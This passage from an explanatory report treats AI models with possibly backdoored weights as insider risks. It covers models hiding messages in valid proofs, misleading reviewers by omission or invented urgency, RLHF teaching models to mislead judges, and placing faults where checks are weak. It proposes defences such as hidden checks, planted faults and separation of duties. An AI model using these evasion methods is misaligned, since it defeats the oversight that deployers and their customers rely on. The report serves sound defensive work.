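| Comparing suppliers | Whether the prices add up | How much reliability is worth |
| Answering a complaint | Whether the order number and refund are right | Whether the explanation is fair |

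The stress calculation shows how partial such a check can be. Engineering software often divides a part into small pieces and solves

$$Ku = f$$

where K describes the stiffness of the pieces, f the loads on them and u how far they move. The scaffold can multiply K by the model's answer for u and see whether the result is f, apart from rounding. But the three small biases that lengthened the bracket's predicted life came from modelling decisions, and the model can make most of those before there is an equation to solve.

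### Correct work can still carry a message

A theorem has many valid proofs, and an author can hide information by choosing which one to write, much as a model can through its choice of words. If a hostile model hid only one bit in every thousand lines, a proof of 13 million lines could carry 13,000 bits, enough for about fifty 256-bit keys. The proof checker's kernel would accept the proof because every step is valid.

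If the firm only needs to know that a theorem is true, it can check the proof and then delete it, but it can't delete verified code that it sells.

When a job has only one right answer, a compromised model has almost no room to hide a message in an answer that passes a check. For example, two matrices have exactly one product, which Freivalds's test can check. The model could still signal by failing on purpose, but the scaffold can hide those failures from outsiders by calculating the failed products itself. Hostile weights are therefore almost harmless for this kind of work.

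### Comparing independent answers

Where no checker exists, the firm can have two or more authors do the same job and compare their answers. This works well if they rarely make the same mistake. Suppose two authors are each wrong on a fraction p of jobs, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. The chance that both are wrong on the same job is

$$\Pr[\text{both wrong}] = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

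If each author is wrong on 1 percent of jobs and their errors are independent, both are wrong on one job in 10,000. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, both are wrong on about one job in 330.

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million inputs. Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs,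 about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes in the same places.

Honest models are likely to find the same problems difficult, so they may make some of the same mistakes. But an attacker who controls one model can't make an uncompromised model repeat a planted error. Comparing the models' work should therefore catch many planted errors, though an attacker could choose a mistake that honest models often make anyway.

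Checking works best when two results should match exactly. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), David Wheeler showed how to use a second compiler to detect Thompson's attack. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source code again. If the output matches, bit for bit, what the suspect compiler produces from its own source code, the suspect contains no rules hidden from that source code, unless the second compiler contains the same ones.

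Two models will almost never write identical programs, but it may be possible to compare the programs' results. The firm could have each model write a stress calculator, run both on every bracket and send any large disagreement to an engineer. This would catch an error that appears only for unusual brackets, provided the other program doesn't share it. However, the second model would also read the firm's confidential files, making it another possible source of leaks.

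Running the same weights twice gives no protection against a backdoor, since both copies respond to the same trigger. A model with a different name may be a modified version of the same base and have inherited its backdoor. Even models with separate bases may not be independent, because one may have been trained on the other's answers, as the Llama-based model was on DeepSeek-R1's, or both may have been trained on the same poisoned web pages.

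To judge whether its models are independent, the firm would need to know each one's base model, its training data and any models whose answers it learned from. Suppliers don't always disclose these, as Cursor's customers discovered. If two of the firm's three models share a base, a backdoor in that base could make both give the same bad answer and outvote the third, so the firm should count the pair as one vote.

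## Misleading the people who review the work

When no software can check a piece of work, a person has to decide whether to accept it. The engineering firm's model can't send mail or release a product, but the staff who read its drafts can send mail, and the engineers who read its code can put it into products. They use their own credentials, so the scaffold's list of permitted actions doesn't restrict them. The scaffold would block a request from the model to send a confidential drawing to a customer. But if a draft reply contains the words "drawing attached", a helpful employee may find the drawing and attach it.

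If hostile weights are to be harmless, reviewers have to reject bad work every time, and the scaffold can't make them do so.

### How bad work wins approval

Persuasion means giving the reviewer reasons. If the firm is choosing a bolt supplier, the model can write a strong case for the one the attacker owns. The engineer can check the arguments and disagree. An honest adviser would also argue for a supplier, so persuasion isn't harmful in itself.

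Manipulation bypasses the reviewer's judgement. For example, the model might add a note to a draft reply saying that the customer's production line has stopped and they need an answer in ten minutes, when the customer never said so. The note is no evidence that the reply is right, but it makes the reviewer feel there is no time to check.

A model can mislead reviewers by omission without stating anything false. Suppose a bracket passes nine of ten load tests and cracks in the other, and the model's summary of the tests describes only the nine passes. A reviewer who checks every sentence of the summary against the files will find no error.

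A model can also benefit from a reviewer's inattention, even if nothing it writes about its work is misleading. For example, an engineer might approve a long code change at the end of the day without reading the part that contains the faulty line.

A remedy for one of these tactics may do nothing for another. Checking the draft against the customer's message would expose the invented emergency, but checking each sentence of the summary wouldn't reveal the missing test. An engineer who is very hard to persuade may still miss problems when tired.

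### What programmers miss in code review

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 developers to review a 160-line change to a web service that contained two planted security flaws. One flaw wrote a user's email address and password to a log file whenever a database error occurred. The other was the use of MD5, an algorithm long known to be weak, to protect passwords. Two security engineers had spotted both flaws in a trial run.

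| Instructions | Found the log flaw | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code (33 people) | 3% | 21% |
| Review it for security problems (41 people) | 46% | 61% |

Braz and colleagues say that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure compares odds. The chance of finding the weak algorithm roughly tripled. Two other groups also got a security checklist, which made no significant difference, even when it was short and written for this change. One developer who had missed the log flaw recalled thinking about structure and readability instead of security.

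A one-line instruction is therefore well worth giving, but more than half of the people who received it still missed the log flaw. The participants were volunteers in an online exercise, and most people who opened the exercise didn't finish it, so the rates in a real company could be higher or lower.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 146 developers each reviewed code with one planted vulnerability. Of the 80 given a well-known kind that lets an attacker hijack a database query, 52 found it, compared with 14 of the 66 given a less familiar failure to check input. The researchers then told everyone who had missed either kind, also 80 people, that the code contained a vulnerability and asked them to look again. Only 20 found it. A firm that distrusts its model is in much the same position as those 80 people, since it has reason to believe there is a flaw but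 doesn't know where.

Reviewers may read AI-written code more warily than a colleague's. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and most reported less initial trust in changes written by AI. But the survey relied on their own accounts and did not observe their reviews. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 people as they reviewed code, some of it labelled as the work of a language model. They gave the labelled code the same scrutiny as the rest but spent more time on it.

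The way a model describes its change may also influence reviewers. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found an association between the style of these descriptions and reviewers' responses. The study was observational, so the association may arise because simple changes are easier both to describe clearly and to approve.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, and Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 survey is a standard reference on it. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, as when an engineer at the firm enters the model's wrong load limit in a drawing. It also leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when the engineer doesn't look for cracks because the model's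 report doesn't mention any. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

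| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't carry over directly to clinics, because no real system made the suggestions. But the study's design fits a compromised model uncomfortably well, because the model's reviewers may have seen months of correct suggestions before the first hostile one.

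Other experiments found a much smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent, they gave up a correct judgement to follow the AI's wrong advice. Time pressure made these errors larger but no more frequent. The 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must have been higher.

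*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four all tested experts on tasks that suited their expertise, while many of the nine tested online workers who had no stake in the answer. This suggests that the firm's engineers will resist wrong advice about brackets better than most experimental subjects would. It is less reassuring about advice on contracts or software security, which the engineers know less about.

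The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels produced by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if that took extra work or if they already thought well of AI.

### Approval by habit

Many scaffolds, unlike the firm's, ask a person to approve each request. This may be no safer than a fixed list if the person always agrees.

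Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid for a study with 1,053 professional testers, in which one request per session was replaced on screen by an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

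Anthropic was arguing for an automatic checker, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer on a live system. Even so, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue.

People seem to read some requests more closely than others. Users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans for whole jobs but only 3 percent of its single commands. A plan may be easier to judge than a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that poor user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information for anyone to judge it. For example, a request to run a script may not show what the script does.

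Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an imaginary assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action allowed 40 percent of the excessive ones. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask me" and saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but they approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison is rough because Yan added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, and the requests they saw depended on their own rules, but it doesn't support the idea that fewer requests are enough to restore attention.

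A long run of approvals is also poor evidence that a model deserves more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that people may keep approving because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, so a system that learns permissions from past approvals could wrongly treat those approvals as signs of trust.

### Persuasion trials

Large experiments have tested whether AI can change people's minds when instructed to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked with a language model that argued for a set position on a political issue. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month after one of the experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained. Conversation also persuaded people more than a fixed message did. The firm's reviewers mostly read finished text, so this last result is mildly reassuring unless they can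 also question the model about it.

But approving work is an action, and a change of opinion may not predict it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in total. Some talked with a model that tried to get them to sign a real petition with their name and email address, while a control group talked with a model about a neutral topic. The persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

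The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Packing the conversation with information was effective at changing opinions but was the least effective of the eight strategies at getting signatures. Most of the effect on signing came from people who already supported the cause. If this holds at work, a manager couldn't find out how much a model had influenced reviewers by asking them whether their views had changed. A reviewer who already wants to finish the job may need little encouragement to approve the work.

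The trials show that models can get people to act, but the trials don't give a rate that applies to engineering reviews. Signing a petition takes little effort, and the participants were paid to take part, whereas an engineer who approves a bracket has professional duties and can check the calculation.

Warnings can make people less susceptible to persuasion by an AI model. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short notice that language models may have motives to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in people's attitudes by about 48 percent. Also telling them which way the model would argue had no clear additional effect. The firm could put a similar notice above every draft, although people who see it hundreds of times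 may stop noticing it.

### Training a model to please its judges

A model may become better at winning approval even if nobody wants it to mislead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. If the raters can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones, this training rewards answers that look correct, even when they are wrong.

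Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that after RLHF, models were hardly more often correct, but human judges accepted more of their wrong answers. The judges had three minutes to assess an answer about a long story, or ten to assess a program. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent in the version of the story task with the largest effect, and by 18.3 percentage points for programs. A detector that was nearly perfect at recognising sleeper agents did no better than chance on these models.

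The result looks weaker now that Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have examined the code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training had cut the stories short, and that in about 86 to 88 percent of cases the remaining part didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The software that scored the answers wasn't given the story, so it could reward an argument for being plausible but not for being correct. When they fixed these faults and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training and the problem disappeared. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human judges.

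The critics still accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they argue that Wen and colleagues' set-up was too unrealistic to show how often ordinary training has this effect. That objection matters less when the developer is the attacker, because the developer can deliberately reward plausible wrong answers. Whether or not the training was realistic, the human judges did accept more wrong answers from the resulting models.

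*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found a gap between pleasing users and informing them. Training on feedback increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. But in a shopping task, the training also led to more unverified claims, empty rhetoric, vague wording, and true statements chosen to mislead. An uncompromised model can therefore leave out the cracked bracket too, so the omission is weak evidence of sabotage.

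### Five faults and two reviewers

Suppose the model's code contains five faults, and that an engineer has a 60 percent chance of catching each one, independently of the others. That is near the top of the range in the code-review experiments. The chance of catching all five is

$$0.6^5 \approx 0.08$$

If a second engineer with the same ability reviews the code independently, a fault escapes only when both miss it, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The chance that the two of them catch all five between them is then

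$$(1 - 0.4^2)^5 = 0.84^5 \approx 0.42$$

A second reviewer makes a clean result about five times as likely, but at least one fault still gets through more often than not.

The same figures are more encouraging if the reviewer only needs to notice that something is wrong. A single reviewer has a 99 percent chance of catching at least one of the five faults, since 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99. If that prompts a thorough search, the firm may find the others. If someone plants only one fault, the reviewer has a 60 percent chance of catching it, and the firm will probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

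In practice, reviewers aren't independent, because at many companies they would all start from the model's own summary of what it changed and why. If the summary describes a file as a routine update, they may all skip that file and miss a fault in it. A false assurance that the code is secure could have the same effect. Adding more reviewers won't help if they read the same summary.

The earlier formula for two authors who make the same mistakes also works for two reviewers who miss the same faults. With a miss rate of 0.4, it leads to these results:

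| Reviewers | Chance that a given fault escapes | Chance of catching all five |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 8% |
| Two, independent | 16% | 42% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 28% | 19% |
| Two who miss exactly the same faults | 40% | 8% |

Replacing human reviewers with software doesn't remove the difficulty. In *CyberDual* (2026), two related AI reviewers missed mostly the same planted attacks in one setting and mostly different ones in another. A company that requires two people to approve a release should therefore measure how often they miss the same problems, and should at least withhold the model's summary from one of them.

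### Reviewing without the model's explanation

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic checker that sees what the user asked for and what the agent is trying to do, but not the agent's messages, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Showing the checker those messages and the results of earlier actions made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

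Human reviewers may need a model's explanations more than software does. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 radiologists on 20 cases each. Those who saw a model's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the model's standard answer, which had little or no explanation. The reasoning didn't noticeably increase deference to wrong diagnoses. Radiologists followed these about 30 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and 25 to 31 percent with the standard answer. But when they saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses and the top one was wrong, they followed it in 63 to 80 percent of cases.

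Part of the gain came from better advice, because the model was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75 percent when it gave the standard answer. The model's errors were also unintentional. Unintentional errors in reasoning may include a visible slip that alerts the reader, but an attacker could train a model to avoid such slips.

As a compromise, an engineer at the firm could read the code first, write down any concerns and only then open the model's account of it. Comments in the code are part of that account, so the scaffold should hide them for the first reading. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which asking people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. Explanations also reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone.

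This doesn't work when the explanation is the product. A reviewer can check a summary of load tests only against the test files, and one who reads them all has done the model's job. The firm could do this for a random tenth of its summaries. If the model left an important result out of only one summary, the check would have a 10 percent chance of including that summary. If the model did so in 20, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, provided the reviewer recognised the omission.

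### Planting known faults

The firm can measure how attentive its reviewers are by having a colleague insert known faults into some of the code before review, keep a list of them, and remove any that remain before release. Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command was a test of this kind, and it showed the decline over a session that the approval figures did not show.

Small tests give only rough estimates. If an engineer finds 12 of 20 planted faults, the best estimate of the detection rate is 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. If the engineer finds 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 percent.

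Planted faults can also be used to estimate how many of the model's own faults remain. If the same engineer found six of the model's faults while catching 60 percent of the planted ones, the model's code probably had about 6 / 0.6 = 10 faults, so about four remain. This assumes that the model's faults are as easy to find as the planted ones. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, the same reviewers did far better on one flaw than on the other, so the choice of planted faults can change the estimate a lot. Deliberate sabotage may be harder to find than anything a colleague thinks of planting, which would make the estimate too low.

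The test may still do some good, because engineers who know there may be planted faults have a reason to look for them, much like the developers whom Braz and colleagues told to look for security problems.

### Limiting the volume

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

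The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month, as before, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Automatic reviewers took over much of the rest.

The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, which suggests that lighter review caused no sudden drop in quality. But that measure counts only faults that somebody noticed, and the researchers warn that it can miss defects and incidents. It would be especially likely to miss sabotage meant to stay hidden until someone used it.

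The firm could base its limit on how much time its reviewers have. If careful review of a change takes 20 minutes and an engineer can spare two hours a day, the model should submit no more than six changes a day to that engineer. Yan's results suggest that the engineer may not use the extra time well, so the firm would still need to plant faults to check whether review improves. The firm would also lose some of the speed it adopted the model for. It could exempt minor changes from the limit, but someone would have to decide which changes are minor, and the model's own description of a change is a bad basis for that decision.

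## What research on human insiders adds

Banks, intelligence agencies and nuclear plants have always had to give some people access they could abuse. Here, an insider threat means harm done through access that an organisation properly granted. In a guide from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) use a broader definition that includes former employees and people who do harm unintentionally.

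The engineering firm built its scaffold to block actions the model has no permission to take, as one would to stop an intruder. A strange login or a blocked connection can reveal an intruder's attempt to break in, but the compromised model doesn't need to break in, because the firm installed it, gives it project files every day and asks it for code. In a statement to a US House committee, CERT said that software has trouble detecting malicious insiders because they usually commit their crimes by "performing the same types of online actions they do every day". The model's malicious actions are hard to detect in the scaffold's log for the same reason.

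### What the case files contain

CERT began collecting insider cases in 2001, at first with the US Secret Service, and had more than 3,000 by 2021. The Software Engineering Institute (2011), which houses CERT, sorted 640 crimes in the United States into 248 frauds, 134 cases of sabotage, 120 of espionage, 84 thefts of intellectual property and 54 others.

The fraud cases are the closest match to a compromised model. In the typical case that Carnegie Mellon University (2006) describes, a current employee logged in with their own password and used only legitimate commands, at work and during working hours. The sabotage cases are a worse match. In *Insider Threat Study*, Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) examined 49 incidents and found that most of the attackers were former employees, and fewer than half still had authorised access. Most victims noticed only when a system behaved oddly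 or stopped working, whereas a model can write a slightly wrong stress calculation without causing either.

A later *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) analysed 67 insider frauds, mostly against financial organisations. On average, insiders began the fraud more than five years after being hired, and their employers took almost 32 months to detect it. Audits uncovered 41 percent of the cases, and software was known to have helped in only 6 percent. Customers noticed 30 percent, but a firm whose customers rely on its brackets would want to find a problem before they do.

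If the firm took 32 months to detect its model's sabotage, an engineer who approved six changes a day would have approved about 4,000 by then. This is only a rough indication, because a model that planted faults more often than a fraudster steals might be detected sooner.

Almost all the fraud cases ended in a conviction. Cummings and colleagues warn that employers often don't prosecute, because the sums are small or the employers fear bad publicity. The files also don't include undiscovered frauds, so the true average duration may well be longer than 32 months.

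CERT's files also show how information left. Gardner and colleagues count 141 incidents involving email, 90 involving removable media such as memory sticks, 80 involving paper, 61 involving the web and 42 in which somebody talked. The firm's model has no email account and can't plug in a memory stick, but its letters resemble the paper and the talk because a person carries them past the technical controls. Among the sabotage methods, changing critical data (135 incidents) was more common than deleting it (91). A changed number can stay in use for years because people are less likely to notice it than a missing one.

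### Ignored warnings and trusted safeguards

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects failures from armies, banks, bodyguard units and intelligence agencies for people who guard nuclear sites. One concerns Nidal Hasan, a US Army major who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Hasan had defended suicide bombers to colleagues for years, yet every formal evaluation of him was positive. The army kept more detailed files only locally and destroyed them when an officer moved on. Two offices of an FBI-run task force each believed the other was monitoring Hasan's emails to a suspected terrorist, so neither did.

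The firm could miss warnings in the same way. If each engineer quietly fixes faults in the model's work, nobody will see that most of the faults were in work for one customer. The firm should record every fault in one place, with the job and the version of the model, even when the fix takes only a minute.

Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97 percent of the insiders had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. That figure looks back from people already known to be guilty. Suppose one employee in 10,000 becomes a saboteur and 10 percent of all employees worry somebody at some point. The chance that a worrying employee is a saboteur is then

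$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.97}{0.10} \approx 0.001$$

or about one in a thousand. Such warnings justify a closer look, but most of the people they point to will be innocent.

People can also stop checking warnings when too many are false. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking. The firm's staff would soon stop checking the warnings from a hidden-message detector that flagged nearly every honest letter.

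Other organisations relied too heavily on one safeguard. Researchers tested 120 types of seal meant to show whether anyone has opened a container. Using materials from a hardware store, they defeated every type in about five minutes on average, and the usual inspections did not reveal it. At a Russian nuclear institute, staff leaving the vault had to pass two radiation monitors. The institute switched off the more sensitive one every Thursday because a medical laboratory next door kept setting it off, so any insider planning a theft would have known to choose that day.

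Bunn and Sagan recommend several layers of protection, so that an insider who gets past one still faces the others. They also caution against relying on background checks, since some employees turn to crime only after years in the job, and others are threatened into it. The scan the firm ran before installing the model is a kind of background check.

### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and began selling secrets to Soviet military intelligence three years later. He continued, with breaks, until his arrest in February 2001. He pleaded guilty to 15 counts and received a life sentence.

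Hanssen worked in counterintelligence, the part of the FBI that hunts for spies. The job gave him secrets to sell and let him monitor the FBI's search for spies. According to Bunn and Sagan, he searched the FBI's own database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. When he thought he was close to being caught, he changed how he made contact with the Russians. He also avoided moves within the FBI that would have required a lie detector test.

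The FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer for Robert Hanssen's spying. It identified Hanssen only after paying a former Russian intelligence officer for a file that included a recording of the spy's voice. The decisive evidence came from outside the FBI, where Hanssen couldn't monitor or alter it.

**The lesson for a deployer is to keep the checks where the model can't see them.** The firm's model reads whole folders of code and documents, which may include the security scanner's settings, the review schedule or the list of faults that a colleague planted to test the reviewers. A compromised model that has read them can put its own faults where they are less likely to be caught. The model needs some tests to do its job, but the firm can keep a second set where the model has no permission to read, and run it on the finished code.

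Keeping checks secret has limited value, because whoever shaped the weights can study the popular scanners and guess what most companies check. A check should therefore still be useful if the attacker knows about it.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is free software for compressing files, and most versions of the Linux operating system include it. A single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began submitting useful improvements. The following year several other accounts, which investigators later suspected were fake, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to let someone else help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer, with the authority to publish new versions.

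In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils that contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the program that handles remote logins. Jia Tan disguised the malicious code as test data and included a step needed to activate it only in the packaged release, so a reviewer who read the public source code would not have found that step.

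Andres Freund, a Microsoft software engineer, noticed in March that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

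Jia Tan had all the permissions needed to publish the release, and had earned them with about two years of real work. That work was almost no evidence of whether Jia Tan was honest, because an attacker who wanted to become a maintainer would have sent in useful improvements just as an honest volunteer would.

**A record of good work does not justify less review.** A compromised model behaves well until its trigger appears, so the firm should expect a year of sound code whether or not the model is compromised. If the firm reviews every change in the first year and one in five in the second, it makes sabotage easier without having learned much about the model. It would do better to base the amount of review on how much damage a fault could do, so that a load calculation still gets a full review in the tenth year.

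### Three controls on insiders

Organisations that can't tell which of their people are dishonest limit what any one of them can do. Three of their usual rules could also apply to a model, although they don't help equally with leaks, sabotage and misleading explanations:

| Control | Leaking | Sabotage | Misleading reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Protects secrets the job doesn't need | Limits which products the model can spoil | Little effect |
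| Separation of duties | Helps if whatever writes the letter never sees the files | Helps if someone else writes and runs the tests | Helps if the evidence reaches the reviewer directly |
| Two-person rule | Little effect on a well-hidden message | Helps if both people check the work independently | Helps if one of them hasn't read the model's account |

A good scaffold already follows least privilege, the rule of granting only the access a job requires. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, points out that even a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights on a company's treasury account, because ability and authority are separate. Many deployers forget this and give a more capable model wider access simply because the model could use it. But least privilege can't remove access that the job needs, and in more than half of the frauds that Cummings and colleagues studied,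 the insider used access that the employer had authorised at some point.

Separation of duties divides a task so that no one person can both do something and hide it. An IT manager at one state agency could both change a program and release the new version. The manager disabled a single line of code that notified the security office whenever anyone used a certain function, and then committed fraud for more than two years. If a colleague had been required to compare the old and new versions before release, the disabled line would have been easy to see.

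At the firm, the model shouldn't do all three of writing the code, choosing the tests and reporting the results. The scaffold can run tests that an engineer wrote and show the results directly to the reviewer. With the bracket that passed nine load tests and cracked in the tenth, the reviewer would then see the failure even if the model's summary left it out. The CERT National Insider Threat Center's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018) notes that small organisations may have too few IT staff to separate duties. Software can take over some of these roles cheaply. But if a second copy of the same model writes the tests, one employee in effect has both jobs.

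The two-person rule requires two people to act together to do something important, such as opening a vault. Northern Bank in Belfast had such a rule in 2004. Thieves took the families of two managers hostage, and the managers helped them steal £26 million. The same threat worked on both managers, so requiring a second person added no protection.

Collusion between insiders seems to be uncommon. In the Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), only 11.5 percent of insiders had worked with another insider. Most of the rest would have needed to recruit or deceive a colleague if their employers had enforced a two-person rule. A model can't bribe the firm's engineers or threaten their families, but it can try to use one misleading summary to deceive both engineers whose approval the rule requires.

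### Where the comparison fails

In some ways a suspect model is much easier to investigate than a suspect employee. The firm can copy the weights and repeat a job under identical conditions without the model remembering earlier attempts. Detecting a gap like Hirundo's takes about 580 apps. A model can write the same app that many times over a weekend, but any employee asked to do so would become suspicious.

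Replay also allows a check that the scaffold can't make during normal work. The firm can rerun a job with a false bid price in the confidential file, keep everything else the same (including the random numbers that pick the tokens), and see whether the letter to the customer changes. Even an honest model may choose slightly different words after an irrelevant change, so one difference isn't proof of a leak. A pattern of changes that tracks the price would be much stronger evidence. The test only works if the replay includes the trigger, which the firm can ensure if it kept the full input of a suspicious job.

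A model also has no life outside work in which an outsider could befriend or bribe it. Outsiders recruited or induced 14 percent of the human insiders in the Software Engineering Institute's figures. Nobody can change the model after installation as long as the firm keeps its weights fixed. But whoever shaped the weights may have compromised the model before the firm downloaded it, and a customer's message can then trigger the harmful behavior.

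The model has no private life, so it also gives fewer warning signs. The worrying behaviours that Gardner and colleagues list most often include open discontent, suspicious foreign travel and financial conflicts of interest. An investigator can look for these in a person without examining their work. With a model, the firm can examine only the model's inputs, outputs and internal activity.

The other large difference is that all copies of a model share the same fault. Suppose a company has 100 employees, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being a saboteur. It should expect about one saboteur, and the other 99 employees may notice the sabotage. If the company instead has 100 copies of one model, and there is a 1 percent chance that the weights are hostile, the expected number of saboteurs is still one, but there is a 99 percent chance of none and a 1 percent chance of 100. If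 all 100 are hostile, the company can't solve the problem by removing one copy, and it can't rely on the others to report sabotage.

Those copies can also produce work faster than people can review it, as the growing number of code changes already shows. A human fraudster may need months to divert a few payments, which leaves time for a quarterly audit, but a model could write hundreds of programs between audits. Audits of a model should therefore be timed by how much it has produced, for example one after every 200 changes.

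Finally, employers rely on the threat of punishment to deter insiders. Investigators listed a lack of deterrence among the reasons for Hanssen's spying, because he was convinced he could get away with it. Nobody has shown that the threat of deletion or legal action reliably deters a model with hostile weights. The threat of legal action might deter the person who shaped those weights, but only if an investigator could prove who that was. Switching the model off does stop it from doing further harm.

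### Nadella's proposal

In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies treat all advanced AI models as insider risks, whether or not their weights are public. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), he argues that a supplier's assurances don't relieve a company of responsibility for what a model does on its behalf. Microsoft sells AI models and also sells security software to companies that use them, so it would benefit if they adopted his proposal.

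Nadella wants companies to assume that a model is compromised and contain it from the start. The controls on what the model can reach and do should be outside it. No model should check its own work or make an important decision alone. Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter, and the company should test the whole system, including how it responds to attacks. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, and companies should tell those affected when a system fails.

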